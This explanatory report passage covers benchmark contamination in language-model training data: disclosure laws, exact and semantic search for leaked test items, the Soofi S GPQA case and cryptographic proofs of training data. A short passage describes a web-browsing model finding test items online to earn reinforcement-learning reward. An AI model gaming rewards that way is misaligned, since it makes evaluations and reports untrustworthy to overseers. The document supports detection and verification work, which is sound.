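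Records of dataset licences have also been unreliable. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of them and had error rates above 50 percent. A later audit traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their sources. Less than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. Information about origins gets lost when people repackage data. If this happens to licences, which have legal consequences, it is very likely to happen to a few hundred test questions that nobody is obliged to track.

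### Where training records have gaps

Many developers start from someone else's model and can document only what they added. The Polish model Bielik v3 is a fine-tuned Mistral model, so even a perfect record of the Polish team's data would leave out most of its training. For a similar reason, Zhang, Kang and their co-authors audited only the stage in which models learn to answer questions about slides. The data used to pretrain the underlying image models is usually not public.

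In their comparison of detectors, Zarzecki and colleagues count the test split of MedQA-USMLE as data that MedGemma did not train on. But Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3, and Zarzecki and colleagues describe Gemma 3's training data as not fully disclosed. Even if Google kept the test split out of the medical fine-tuning, Gemma 3 might have trained on it earlier. Some of the negatives that the study counts as correct on medical questions are therefore less certain than those for Pythia or OLMo 2.

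Developers often continue to fine-tune a model after its release. A training record from the release date is then incomplete for the version that someone tests six months later, even if both versions have the same name.

**Data from other models.** When a developer trains a model on text generated by a teacher model, an auditor can search that text for evaluation items if the training record includes it. Copies that the teacher produced from memory are no harder to find than copies from the web. If the developer records only the teacher's name, the auditor needs the teacher's training record, and perhaps the record of the teacher's teacher. Even those records would not show what text the teacher generated for the student.

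In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task don't exist until the run begins, so a list of documents collected beforehand can't include them. A complete record would contain the problems, the reference answers, the programs that check the attempts, and preferably the attempts themselves. If the model can browse the web or open code repositories while it works, the developer should also log what it reads. Otherwise, the model could find a test item online and earn a reward for using it, even though the item isn't in any dataset. This stage matters in practice because the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's training data were in a reinforcement learning dataset.

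A dataset's name may not reveal that it shares data with a benchmark. WSI-Bench and WSI-VQA are separate datasets, but Zhang, Kang and their co-authors found that the WSI-Bench train split includes every patient in the WSI-VQA test split. A developer who trained on the WSI-Bench train split could truthfully say that it had never used WSI-VQA. Whether this breaks an exclusion claim depends on the matching rule, since two datasets can share a patient without sharing a question. WSI-Bench's train split also includes 83.1 percent of the patients in its own test split. One training set, SlideInstruction+, shared no patients with any of the four benchmarks, so developers can avoid the problem by checking identifiers instead of names.

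Mathematics datasets have the same problem. Zarzecki and colleagues list "Competition Math", another name for MATH, among OLMo 2's post-training data. The name alone does not show which split the developers used.

### Whether anyone can check that nothing is missing

An auditor can check that the texts in a training record are real, but it is much harder to check that none are missing. Shen and colleagues point out that verifying completeness is very difficult for someone who doesn't know which missing texts to test for. Comparing token totals would not help much either, because a test set can be too small to change a rounded total. At roughly 200 tokens per problem, the GSM8K test split has about 260,000 tokens, which is less than one part in 20 million of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens.

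If a model recites a long, distinctive test item that is not in the training record, the record is probably incomplete or belongs to a different model. Statistical tests are therefore useful even to people who prefer provenance, although failing to find such an item does not show that the record is complete. Recitation is not quite conclusive evidence of an omission. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word although the passages did not appear in their training data, apparently by piecing together fragments of other texts. The auditor would therefore need an item that is hard to assemble from related material.

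For fully open models such as Olmo 3, the remaining doubt about whether the training record is complete is fairly small. Outsiders have searched the published data and found leaked test items, which a developer trying to hide contamination would probably not have published. Most developers publish far less, so readers have to rely on legally required disclosures.

### What the European Union requires

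Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details. The summary has to cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, which is exactly the scope an exclusion claim needs. But the level of detail is far too low:

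- Providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data they used for that modality, such as text or images. They describe the rest in general terms.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, they state whether they have such agreements and which modalities the data covers.
- They name other private datasets only if these are publicly known.
- For websites they crawled themselves, they list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is less.
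- For synthetic data, they name the models that generated it if those are on the market, and otherwise provide information about them.
- For remaining sources, including human-generated data for reinforcement learning, they write a narrative description.

If a provider used 5.9 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only datasets above 177 billion tokens. The GSM8K test split is more than half a million times smaller than that. The test split could be on a listed domain such as github.com, but the domain name doesn't show which pages the provider used. The required questions about data processing concern copyright opt-outs and illegal content, so a provider doesn't have to say whether it removed test sets.

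The rules also allow gaps in training records. A company that modifies another provider's model reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original model. Providers who train their own models further can normally update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models released before August 2025. These providers may leave out information they can't obtain with reasonable effort, provided they state and justify the gaps.

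Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But according to the Commission's notice, the EU's AI Office will assess whether providers have filled in the template correctly but will not check whether they trained on specific content. In principle, the Office could obtain much better records, because it can demand documents from developers of the most powerful models and commission independent evaluations with access to source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It is expected to begin with safety and security (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*), so benchmark contamination is unlikely to be an early priority.

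Many providers were slow to publish even these summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, so anyone tracing Bielik's data back to its Mistral base model would have found no summary. By August, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had published summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, though the researchers found some of them almost by accident.

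Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 criteria. The summary for Phi-4 scored 33 percent for transparency, partly because its answer to a question about training data was that Microsoft follows the relevant laws. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored 93 percent. These scores measure how well a provider completed the template, and a provider can score very well while revealing little. Bria AI, which reports using only licensed data, received full marks for the section on private datasets, where the template requires almost no detail.

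### What California requires

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether and why it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. When describing its cleaning, a developer could mention that it removed test items, but it doesn't have to list the items or the rule it used to match them.

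An earlier, somewhat stronger draft of the law required "a description" of the datasets. Shen and colleagues report that legislators changed this to a high-level summary after industry groups objected. The resulting disclosures vary widely. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. OpenAI's is similarly general and mentions public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues don't consider any of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Disclosures this general also can't establish whether a model trained on a particular test split.

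The law remains in force while xAI challenges it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to block the law temporarily and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. A victory for California would preserve the summaries but not make them more detailed.

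In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers compare companies more broadly by scoring how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Even a perfect score would show only that a company had published the requested information, and somebody would still have to search the training data for the evaluation set.

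### The critique of disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues identify three problems with transparency policy, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is a mismatch between what legislators want to achieve and what they make companies disclose. It is especially wide for benchmarks, because no current rule requires membership access. The closest rule Shen and colleagues found is an EU AI Act provision that training data for high-risk systems should be as free of errors as possible. This might cover test items if regulators regard them as errors, but that seems a stretch, and the provision is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the high-risk rules, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

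The EU designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, not to verify benchmark scores. A list of crawled domains may be useful to a newspaper, for example. But the Commission also hopes that the summaries will let researchers evaluate a model's limitations, and they are often too vague for that.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent had incorrect labels for vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped random sampling. Training data is harder to check because inspectors can't buy a company's training set as they can food. California has not assigned enforcement of AB 2013 to a specific agency, and penalties under its unfair competition law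 are at most $2,500 per violation.

The impact gap is that even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, because readers may not understand it or may have no better product to choose. This seems less serious for benchmarks than for consumer protection, because the researchers who maintain leaderboards, unlike most customers, would read a list of contaminated test items and could remove a score the same day.

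### Why developers withhold training data

Copyright gives developers a strong reason to keep their data sources secret. A detailed list could help authors and publishers sue, and Shen and colleagues note that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. In its statement, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it says it uses under licences or as the law permits.

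Privacy can also be a good reason not to publish training data. Some companies train on conversations with users, and publishing these would harm the people whom privacy rules are meant to protect. Removing names is not always enough, because other details in a conversation can identify someone.

Companies also fear helping their competitors. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's lawsuit describes its datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that the law would force it to publish. The state's argument works because the law requires so little disclosure, and xAI would have a much better case against a law that required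 a searchable corpus.

These reasons for not publishing a corpus apply much less to answering a question about one split. A developer could search its records for the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and report the matches without revealing any user conversations or supplier names. An unrestricted search service would be riskier, because publishers could use it to look for their own books and rivals could use it to map the data. Limiting searches to published benchmarks would avoid most of this risk. The public would still have to trust the developer's answers, unless an independent auditor could search the confidential data and confirm that the released model was trained on it.

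## Can a search find every copy of a test item?

A complete training record rules out exposure only if a search of it would find every copy of a test item. How likely this is depends on the matching rule and the search method. Developers can now find exact copies with little compute, even in the largest corpora, but reworded copies are much harder to find.

### Hashes and n-grams

The simplest search compares hashes. A developer standardizes spacing and capitalization in every test item and training text, hashes each one, and looks for matches between the two sets. This takes very little computation but, like comparing hashes of whole files, it misses any copy that has a changed word or extra text around the item.

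An n-gram search can find a test item inside a longer text. The developer lists every run of *n* consecutive words in each test item and stores the runs in a table with the items they came from. A program reads the training data once, looks up every run of *n* words in the table, and reports the items that contain a matching run. The table covers only the benchmark, so it stays small however large the training data is.

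Suppose a benchmark contained this problem: "A baker sells 36 rolls on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many rolls does the baker sell in the two days?" One training text repeats it with "Friday" in place of "Tuesday". Another reads: "On Monday a shop's customers bought three dozen rolls, and the next day they bought half that number. What was the total?" The answer to all three versions is 54. The table shows how much of the original each rule would find. The 50-character rule takes every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word.

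| Rule | Exact copy | "Friday" version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole problem | match | no match | no match |
| Runs of 13 words | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Runs of 8 words | 17 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Strings of 50 characters | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The 13-word rule, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, misses the "Friday" version because the changed word is the thirteenth of 24, so every run of 13 words includes it. If the edit had changed "Monday" instead, five of the twelve runs would still have matched. Shorter runs are more likely to match despite such edits, but they also match more stock phrases.

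N-gram matching can't distinguish a harmless edit from one that changes the problem, either. Replacing "half" with "twice" also leaves 9 of the 17 eight-word runs intact, but changes the answer to 108. Whether the edited text counts as a copy depends on how the matching rule treats changed numbers.

### Indexing the whole corpus

An n-gram search has to rescan all the training data for every new benchmark. With a full-text index, the developer indexes the training data once and can then look up any phrase, including questions from benchmarks that appear years later.

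The classic full-text index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them quickly, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. But the list takes up several times as much space as the text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) uses a smaller index from bioinformatics, the FM-index. It stores a compressed rearrangement of the text along with only every 32nd entry of the sorted list, and works out the missing entries when a search needs them.

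The resulting index is 44 percent of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text and other training data in 50 days on a single machine, and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase takes less than half a second, and a 1,000-character phrase takes 8 to 25 seconds. The time and hardware required are therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer to avoid searching its entire training set for exact copies.

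Xu and colleagues check benchmarks by calculating the share of each item's 50-character strings that occur anywhere in the corpus. They call an item clean if the share is below 20 percent, dirty if it is at least 80 percent, and suspicious in between. The "Friday" version of the baker problem would put the original just inside the suspicious range, at 3 of 14 strings (21 percent). They found non-trivial overlap for 12 of 24 benchmarks.

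The highest figure was up to 40 percent, for SQuAD, but much of this overlap is probably source material that was online before the benchmark existed. For reading comprehension benchmarks, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy.

### Searching by meaning

To find reworded copies, a developer can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

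cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The developer embeds every test item and every training text, and retrieves the closest training texts for each item.

Texts with similar embeddings aren't necessarily copies. The "half" and "twice" versions of the baker problem, for example, would probably have very similar embeddings. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each retrieved text was a duplicate. For two programming benchmarks, almost none of the retrieved texts with the lowest cosine similarities were real duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 percent of those with similarities above 0.8.

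They checked the judge against 190 pairs labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96 percent of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 16.5 percent of the partial matches on one benchmark and 30.4 percent on the other. It also accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicate pairs. A search by meaning is thus much better than an n-gram search at finding reworded copies, but an empty result doesn't prove that no copies exist.

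Embedding also takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to embed all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. At that speed, embedding all of the pretraining data would have taken about half a year on the same chips. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, but most outside auditors could not.

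### Matching identifiers

Rewording doesn't matter if each item carries an identifier. In the slide barcode TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, for example, BH is the institution, A0BS the patient and DX1 the slide. An auditor can extract the patient codes from a training set and a benchmark and calculate

overlap = number of test patients also in the training set / number of test patients.

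Zhang and colleagues audited pathology benchmarks and found that the training set PathGen-1.6M includes 70.8 to 94.3 percent of the patients in each of four test sets. New captions or questions about the same slides would not have hidden this overlap.

The method works only where the identifiers survive. A similar check could work for some coding benchmarks. For example, a SWE-bench task ID contains the number of the original pull request, so a developer that kept those numbers with its training code could remove the benchmark's fixes without comparing any text. A typical maths problem copied from website to website has no comparable identifier.

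### Why a sample is not enough

When a full search is too expensive, a developer may search a random sample. A sample that contains a fraction *f* of the training texts misses all *k* copies of a test item with probability

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

A random 1 percent sample of the corpus has a 99 percent chance of missing a single copy of a test item. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the developer would need to search 95 percent of the corpus, and searching the rest would take little extra work.

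A developer who finds no copies in a 1 percent sample of a corpus can be 95 percent confident that the whole corpus contains fewer than about 300 copies, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is about 0.05. But 300 copies could cover 23 percent of the GSM8K test problems, so the sample provides little more information than a fairly weak statistical detector could.

Even this limit holds only if the copies are in separate documents. If someone uploaded the entire test split as one file, a 1 percent sample of documents would miss all 1,319 problems 99 percent of the time.

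### What developers do in practice

Most developers rely on n-grams. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the most detailed accounts. The K2 team used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds shared n-grams, extends each match token by token, and calculates a score in which rare n-grams count for more. They lengthened the question n-grams from 5 tokens to 8 and deleted every document that scored at least 0.85.

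The team searched all its training data for matches with 208 benchmarks, but removed them only for the 18 on which it reports results. For GSM8K and for ARC, a set of science questions, it counted only matches with the test split. The removal covered 88,625 documents, of which 966 matched GSM8K. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for about 85 percent of all matches.

This search is unusually thorough, and others can repeat it because the team has published its pretraining data. It still leaves four gaps in the claim that the test items were excluded from the training data.

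- Removal was unfinished in the supervised fine-tuning style reasoning data and the Arabic corpus when the team compiled its figures. Those two sources contained another 8,462 matching documents.
- Someone who tests the models on one of the other benchmarks can't assume that the training data was clean for it.
- A document that copies only a question scores lower than one that also includes the answer, so it may fall below the threshold. As the experiments with unlabelled AIME questions showed, a model can improve a great deal by training on questions alone.
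- The search won't find paraphrases or translations, as the team itself points out. This matters because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic, and language models that generate training data reword existing text all the time.

Some developers combine methods. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents small models for robots and other devices, searches the pretraining data with 5-grams and the much smaller fine-tuning data with embeddings. This is sensible when resources are limited, but it leaves reworded items in the pretraining data undetected.

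A good search can also miss copies if nobody runs it on the data that contains them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions in an evaluation shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The researchers had checked their other sources but assumed this source was used only for evaluation. Removing the affected questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

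### Does a clean n-gram search make data contamination-free?

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) present a method for preparing web text for training. They ran decon on about 62 million documents, removed the 243 that overlapped with any of nine benchmarks, and concluded that their models had "contamination-free inputs".

The search shows only that the remaining documents have no exact or near-exact matches above the threshold for those nine benchmarks. It doesn't rule out paraphrases. The very low match rate is also not reassuring by itself, because even if each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems appeared in its own document, they would make up only 0.002 percent of 62 million documents.

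It is also unclear what the researchers searched. They write that they removed matches before parsing and filtering the web pages, but the 62 million documents contain about 60 billion tokens, the size of their largest final training set and much smaller than the raw crawl.

Reworded test items are also more of a concern because of how Gowtham and colleagues selected good documents. They trained a classifier to favour texts whose embeddings are close to questions in the benchmarks' train splits. Test questions usually resemble train questions, so a paraphrased test question that survived the n-gram search would be more likely than the average document to end up in the final data. This is speculative, since nobody has searched the FLUX data for paraphrases, but it makes a search by meaning especially worthwhile here.

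Choosing training documents that resemble a benchmark can raise a model's score even if none of them contain copies of test items. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on documents whose word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks. For one of the corpora they used, stricter selection led to higher scores on those seven benchmarks, but the average score on four others showed no such trend. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to have excluded a test set even after choosing training data to suit it.

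### What a search by meaning found in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the best evidence so far of how much ordinary searches miss. They compared Olmo 3's data with four benchmarks: ZebraLogic, MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems) and MuSR (murder mysteries that a program generates from a logical outline).

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, and of 70 percent or more of the larger puzzles. Any of the methods above would have caught them if the developers had applied it to that dataset. The effect on the model's score is less certain. Olmo 3 scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4 percent after preference tuning and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last increase probably came from the copies. They may be right, but preference tuning raised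 the score by more without any copies.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76 percent of CodeForces problems. They then applied published filters to the duplicate pairs to see how many each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
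| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages don't mean that the filters miss 90 percent or more of all copies, because the Olmo team had already removed many near-exact copies from part of the data, and what remained was probably harder to detect than average. The filters also weren't designed to find a different program that solves the same problem. A developer who defines a copy as a shared run of 13 words can truthfully claim to have excluded MBPP from data that contains many solutions to its problems. The table shows that readers can learn almost nothing about semantic duplicates from such a claim.

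The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. The claim is convincing for MBPP, where the single closest training text was already a duplicate for about 90 percent of the problems.

It is less clear whether most of the duplicates found for CodeForces problems are real. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28 percent of problems, and the figure reached 76 percent only when the researchers examined the 100 closest texts. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1 percent of them would find a false duplicate for 63 percent of problems that had no real one. A second, stronger model rechecked every pair the first had accepted, which should have removed many errors, but the researchers don't give an error rate for the two together. But easier problems were more likely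 to have duplicates, as one would expect if most of the duplicates were real.

### What semantic duplicates do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether such duplicates affect accuracy. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. The table gives percent accuracy on the half whose copies the model had seen, followed by accuracy on the unseen half. The semantic duplicates are retold stories for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic, and reworded tasks with new Python solutions for MBPP.

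| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, equally for both halves. The model can't have memorised answers to mysteries it had never seen, so it must have learned something about how to solve this kind of mystery. Fine-tuning on the most similar training texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the score. Accuracy on another set of detective stories didn't improve either, so the researchers call the effect "shallow generalization". But those stories may have been too hard to show any improvement, since Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on them and guessing gives about 24.

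Results on the other two benchmarks are more mixed. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, and more heavily altered puzzles lowered the score to about 28. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also in Olmo's original training data. The 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, rose from 55.3 to 67.0, so the duplicates seem to have improved the model's programming more generally. A score that rises for this reason is not obviously misleading.

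The researchers then tried to reproduce a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that 4 in 10,000 training texts are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem, and added MuSR duplicates at that rate to ordinary fine-tuning data. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained on clean data.

This result is important if the amount of duplication was realistic, which is doubtful. If four in 10,000 training texts duplicated each of MBPP's 257 problems, about 10 percent of all training texts would duplicate some MBPP problem, or somewhat less if one text can duplicate several. That seems very high for a corpus of mostly web pages. MBPP also contains some of the most common programming exercises, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. In their experiment, duplicates made up 5 percent of the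 fine-tuning data.

The result for Olmo 3 is also the weakest of the three. After five passes, the two Qwen models showed a clear gain, but Olmo 3 showed no difference on unseen mysteries. Part of its later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. Semantic duplicates can therefore inflate a score considerably, but we don't yet know how much they inflate the scores of released models.

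### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, outsiders found reworded test questions in the training data of Soofi S, an open German and English model with about 30 billion parameters. A consortium of German research institutes and companies had trained it between March and May. According to the Soofi Project's *Soofi S Base*, about 99 percent of the training mix is publicly obtainable.

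One of the datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrases of the train splits of 25 benchmarks, to teach the model the format of such questions. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), readers of the published data noticed that it also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in English and in machine-translated German. GPQA has no train split. All its questions are in one set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected data by that label. An audit found three more benchmarks with the same problem, though the consortium had not reported scores on them.

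A list of the datasets and splits used for training would have repeated the mistake, since GPQA would have appeared there as a "train" split. Rules that ignore matches with a train split, like K2-Horizon's, also work only if someone has checked what each split contains.

The developers had seen no sign of contamination in the model's behaviour. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent during training, and its scores on uncontaminated benchmarks rose by similar amounts. The original release had reported that the model scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, but the ranking did not change. A consortium member also tested the model on private questions and reported that these tests confirmed the results, but this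 check was not independent.

The consortium now selects splits from a list based on each benchmark's original publication, which would have prevented the error. It also searches its final training mix for shared n-grams. That search alone would probably have missed the paraphrases and almost certainly the German translations.

Participants in the project rightly argue that the incident shows the value of open data, because outsiders could find the problem only by reading the dataset. The developers' screening had failed, and a company with the same faulty software and a secret dataset would probably still be reporting the inflated score. But the discovery also depended on somebody happening to look at the right dataset. Publishing data makes an independent search possible, but readers still need to know whether anyone has done one, and how.

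Outsiders can't search the training data of most models, so they must rely on what the model produces. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models receive a few solved examples and a test question, answer it, and then keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent.

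Some matches are not leaks. All four models in the study reproduced 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, a benchmark whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can sometimes write one sentence after seeing the other. The test also counts only complete, word-for-word copies of a question and its answer. It would probably have missed the GPQA leak in Soofi S, because that model had trained on paraphrases of the questions.

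## Was this record the one that produced the model?

Searching a published corpus can't show that the corpus produced the released weights. A developer could publish a clean corpus but train on that corpus plus the GSM8K test split, and a search of the published corpus would find none of the test questions. The third premise of the argument from provenance, that the recorded run produced the released model, therefore has to be checked separately.

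The most obvious check is to repeat the training run. Outsiders can repeat parts of one, as Banaei and colleagues did when they reran a 50-billion-token stage of a small OLMo 2 model. But a full run is expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of 60 to 120 million dollars for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Even an honest rerun would end with slightly different weights, because graphics chips don't normally add numbers in a fixed order, and rounding means that a different order can change the result. An auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which might include the effect of a small undeclared dataset.

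### Committing to the data in advance

A developer can commit to a particular set of training data by publishing a short cryptographic value, called a commitment, that nobody can later match with different data. A single hash of the entire dataset would work, but an auditor would need the entire dataset to check anything.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the auditor check one text at a time. The developer hashes every text, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. The developer publishes the root. To show that a text is on the list, the developer reveals the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion texts, the path has only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

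To prove that a text is *absent*, the developer has to sort the texts by their hashes before building the tree. Suppose a list has eight texts with the hashes 04, 17, 38, 59, 62, 71, 85 and 93 (real hashes are much longer), and a test question has the hash 44. The developer reveals 38 and 59 along with their paths, which show that they are the third and fourth entries. In a sorted list, 44 would have to be between them, so the question isn't on the list. For a billion texts, such a proof would take about two kilobytes.

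The proof works only if the list is sorted, since a developer could otherwise put 44 at the end and still show 38 and 59 side by side. An auditor with confidential access therefore has to check the order once, or the developer has to prove it cryptographically.

The entries would also have to be short passages, such as every run of 32 tokens, instead of whole web pages, because hashes match only identical texts.

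Even with a perfect proof that the evaluation set is absent from the committed list of training data, the developer still has to show that the training run used this list and nothing else.

### Training logs that an auditor can replay

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, originally as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer keeps a log of the data used at each step and regularly saves the weights as checkpoints. An auditor picks some segments of the log, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts a segment if

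distance(logged weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε,

where the tolerance ε allows for rounding differences.

The value of such a log as evidence depends on when the developer wrote it. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed for small image models that a developer can write a log after training that passes the check but omits data the model trained on. The developer therefore has to commit to the data before anyone knows which texts will be in dispute.

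*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript with the training data, the code and the checkpoints. A random seed fixed in advance determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose either later to fit a false transcript.

Replaying segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that an auditor can run on every segment. They found that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

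*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*.

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, *M* was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*, and then declined. If the transcript lists texts that the model never trained on, this peak is missing, and the auditor can estimate what share of a segment the developer skipped. The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run.

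This test can show that the model trained on the listed texts, but not that it trained on nothing else. A developer who used all of the listed texts and secretly added a test set would produce the same peaks. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method and found that the test couldn't reliably detect added data. Choi and colleagues themselves write that an efficient auditor will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few data points, and a test split is only a few data points relative to a pretraining corpus.

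### How Training Witnesses works

In Liu and Sharma's method, the developer's computer produces the record during training. A separate program, the attestor, runs alongside the training code and writes one entry per weight update.

1. Before the update, the attestor records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next), and hashes of the data batch.
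2. The training code performs the update, and the attestor records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The attestor derives a random number from the entries so far. In the tests, this selected 1 percent of updates for replay. Because the result of the update is already on record, the developer can't wait to see which updates will escape the check and cheat only on those.
4. For a selected update, the attestor restores the earlier state, runs the declared training step again on the declared data, and compares the results.
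5. The attestor signs the entry, which also contains a hash of the previous one, and then discards the signing key. Anyone who later changed, removed or inserted an entry would break the chain.

**Data hashes.** The attestor hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens in the batch, where *L* is 32 in the published example code. For tokens *t*₁ to *t*_L, a fixed base *a* and a large prime *p*, the hash is

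*h* = *t*₁*a*^(*L*−1) + *t*₂*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *t*_L (mod *p*).

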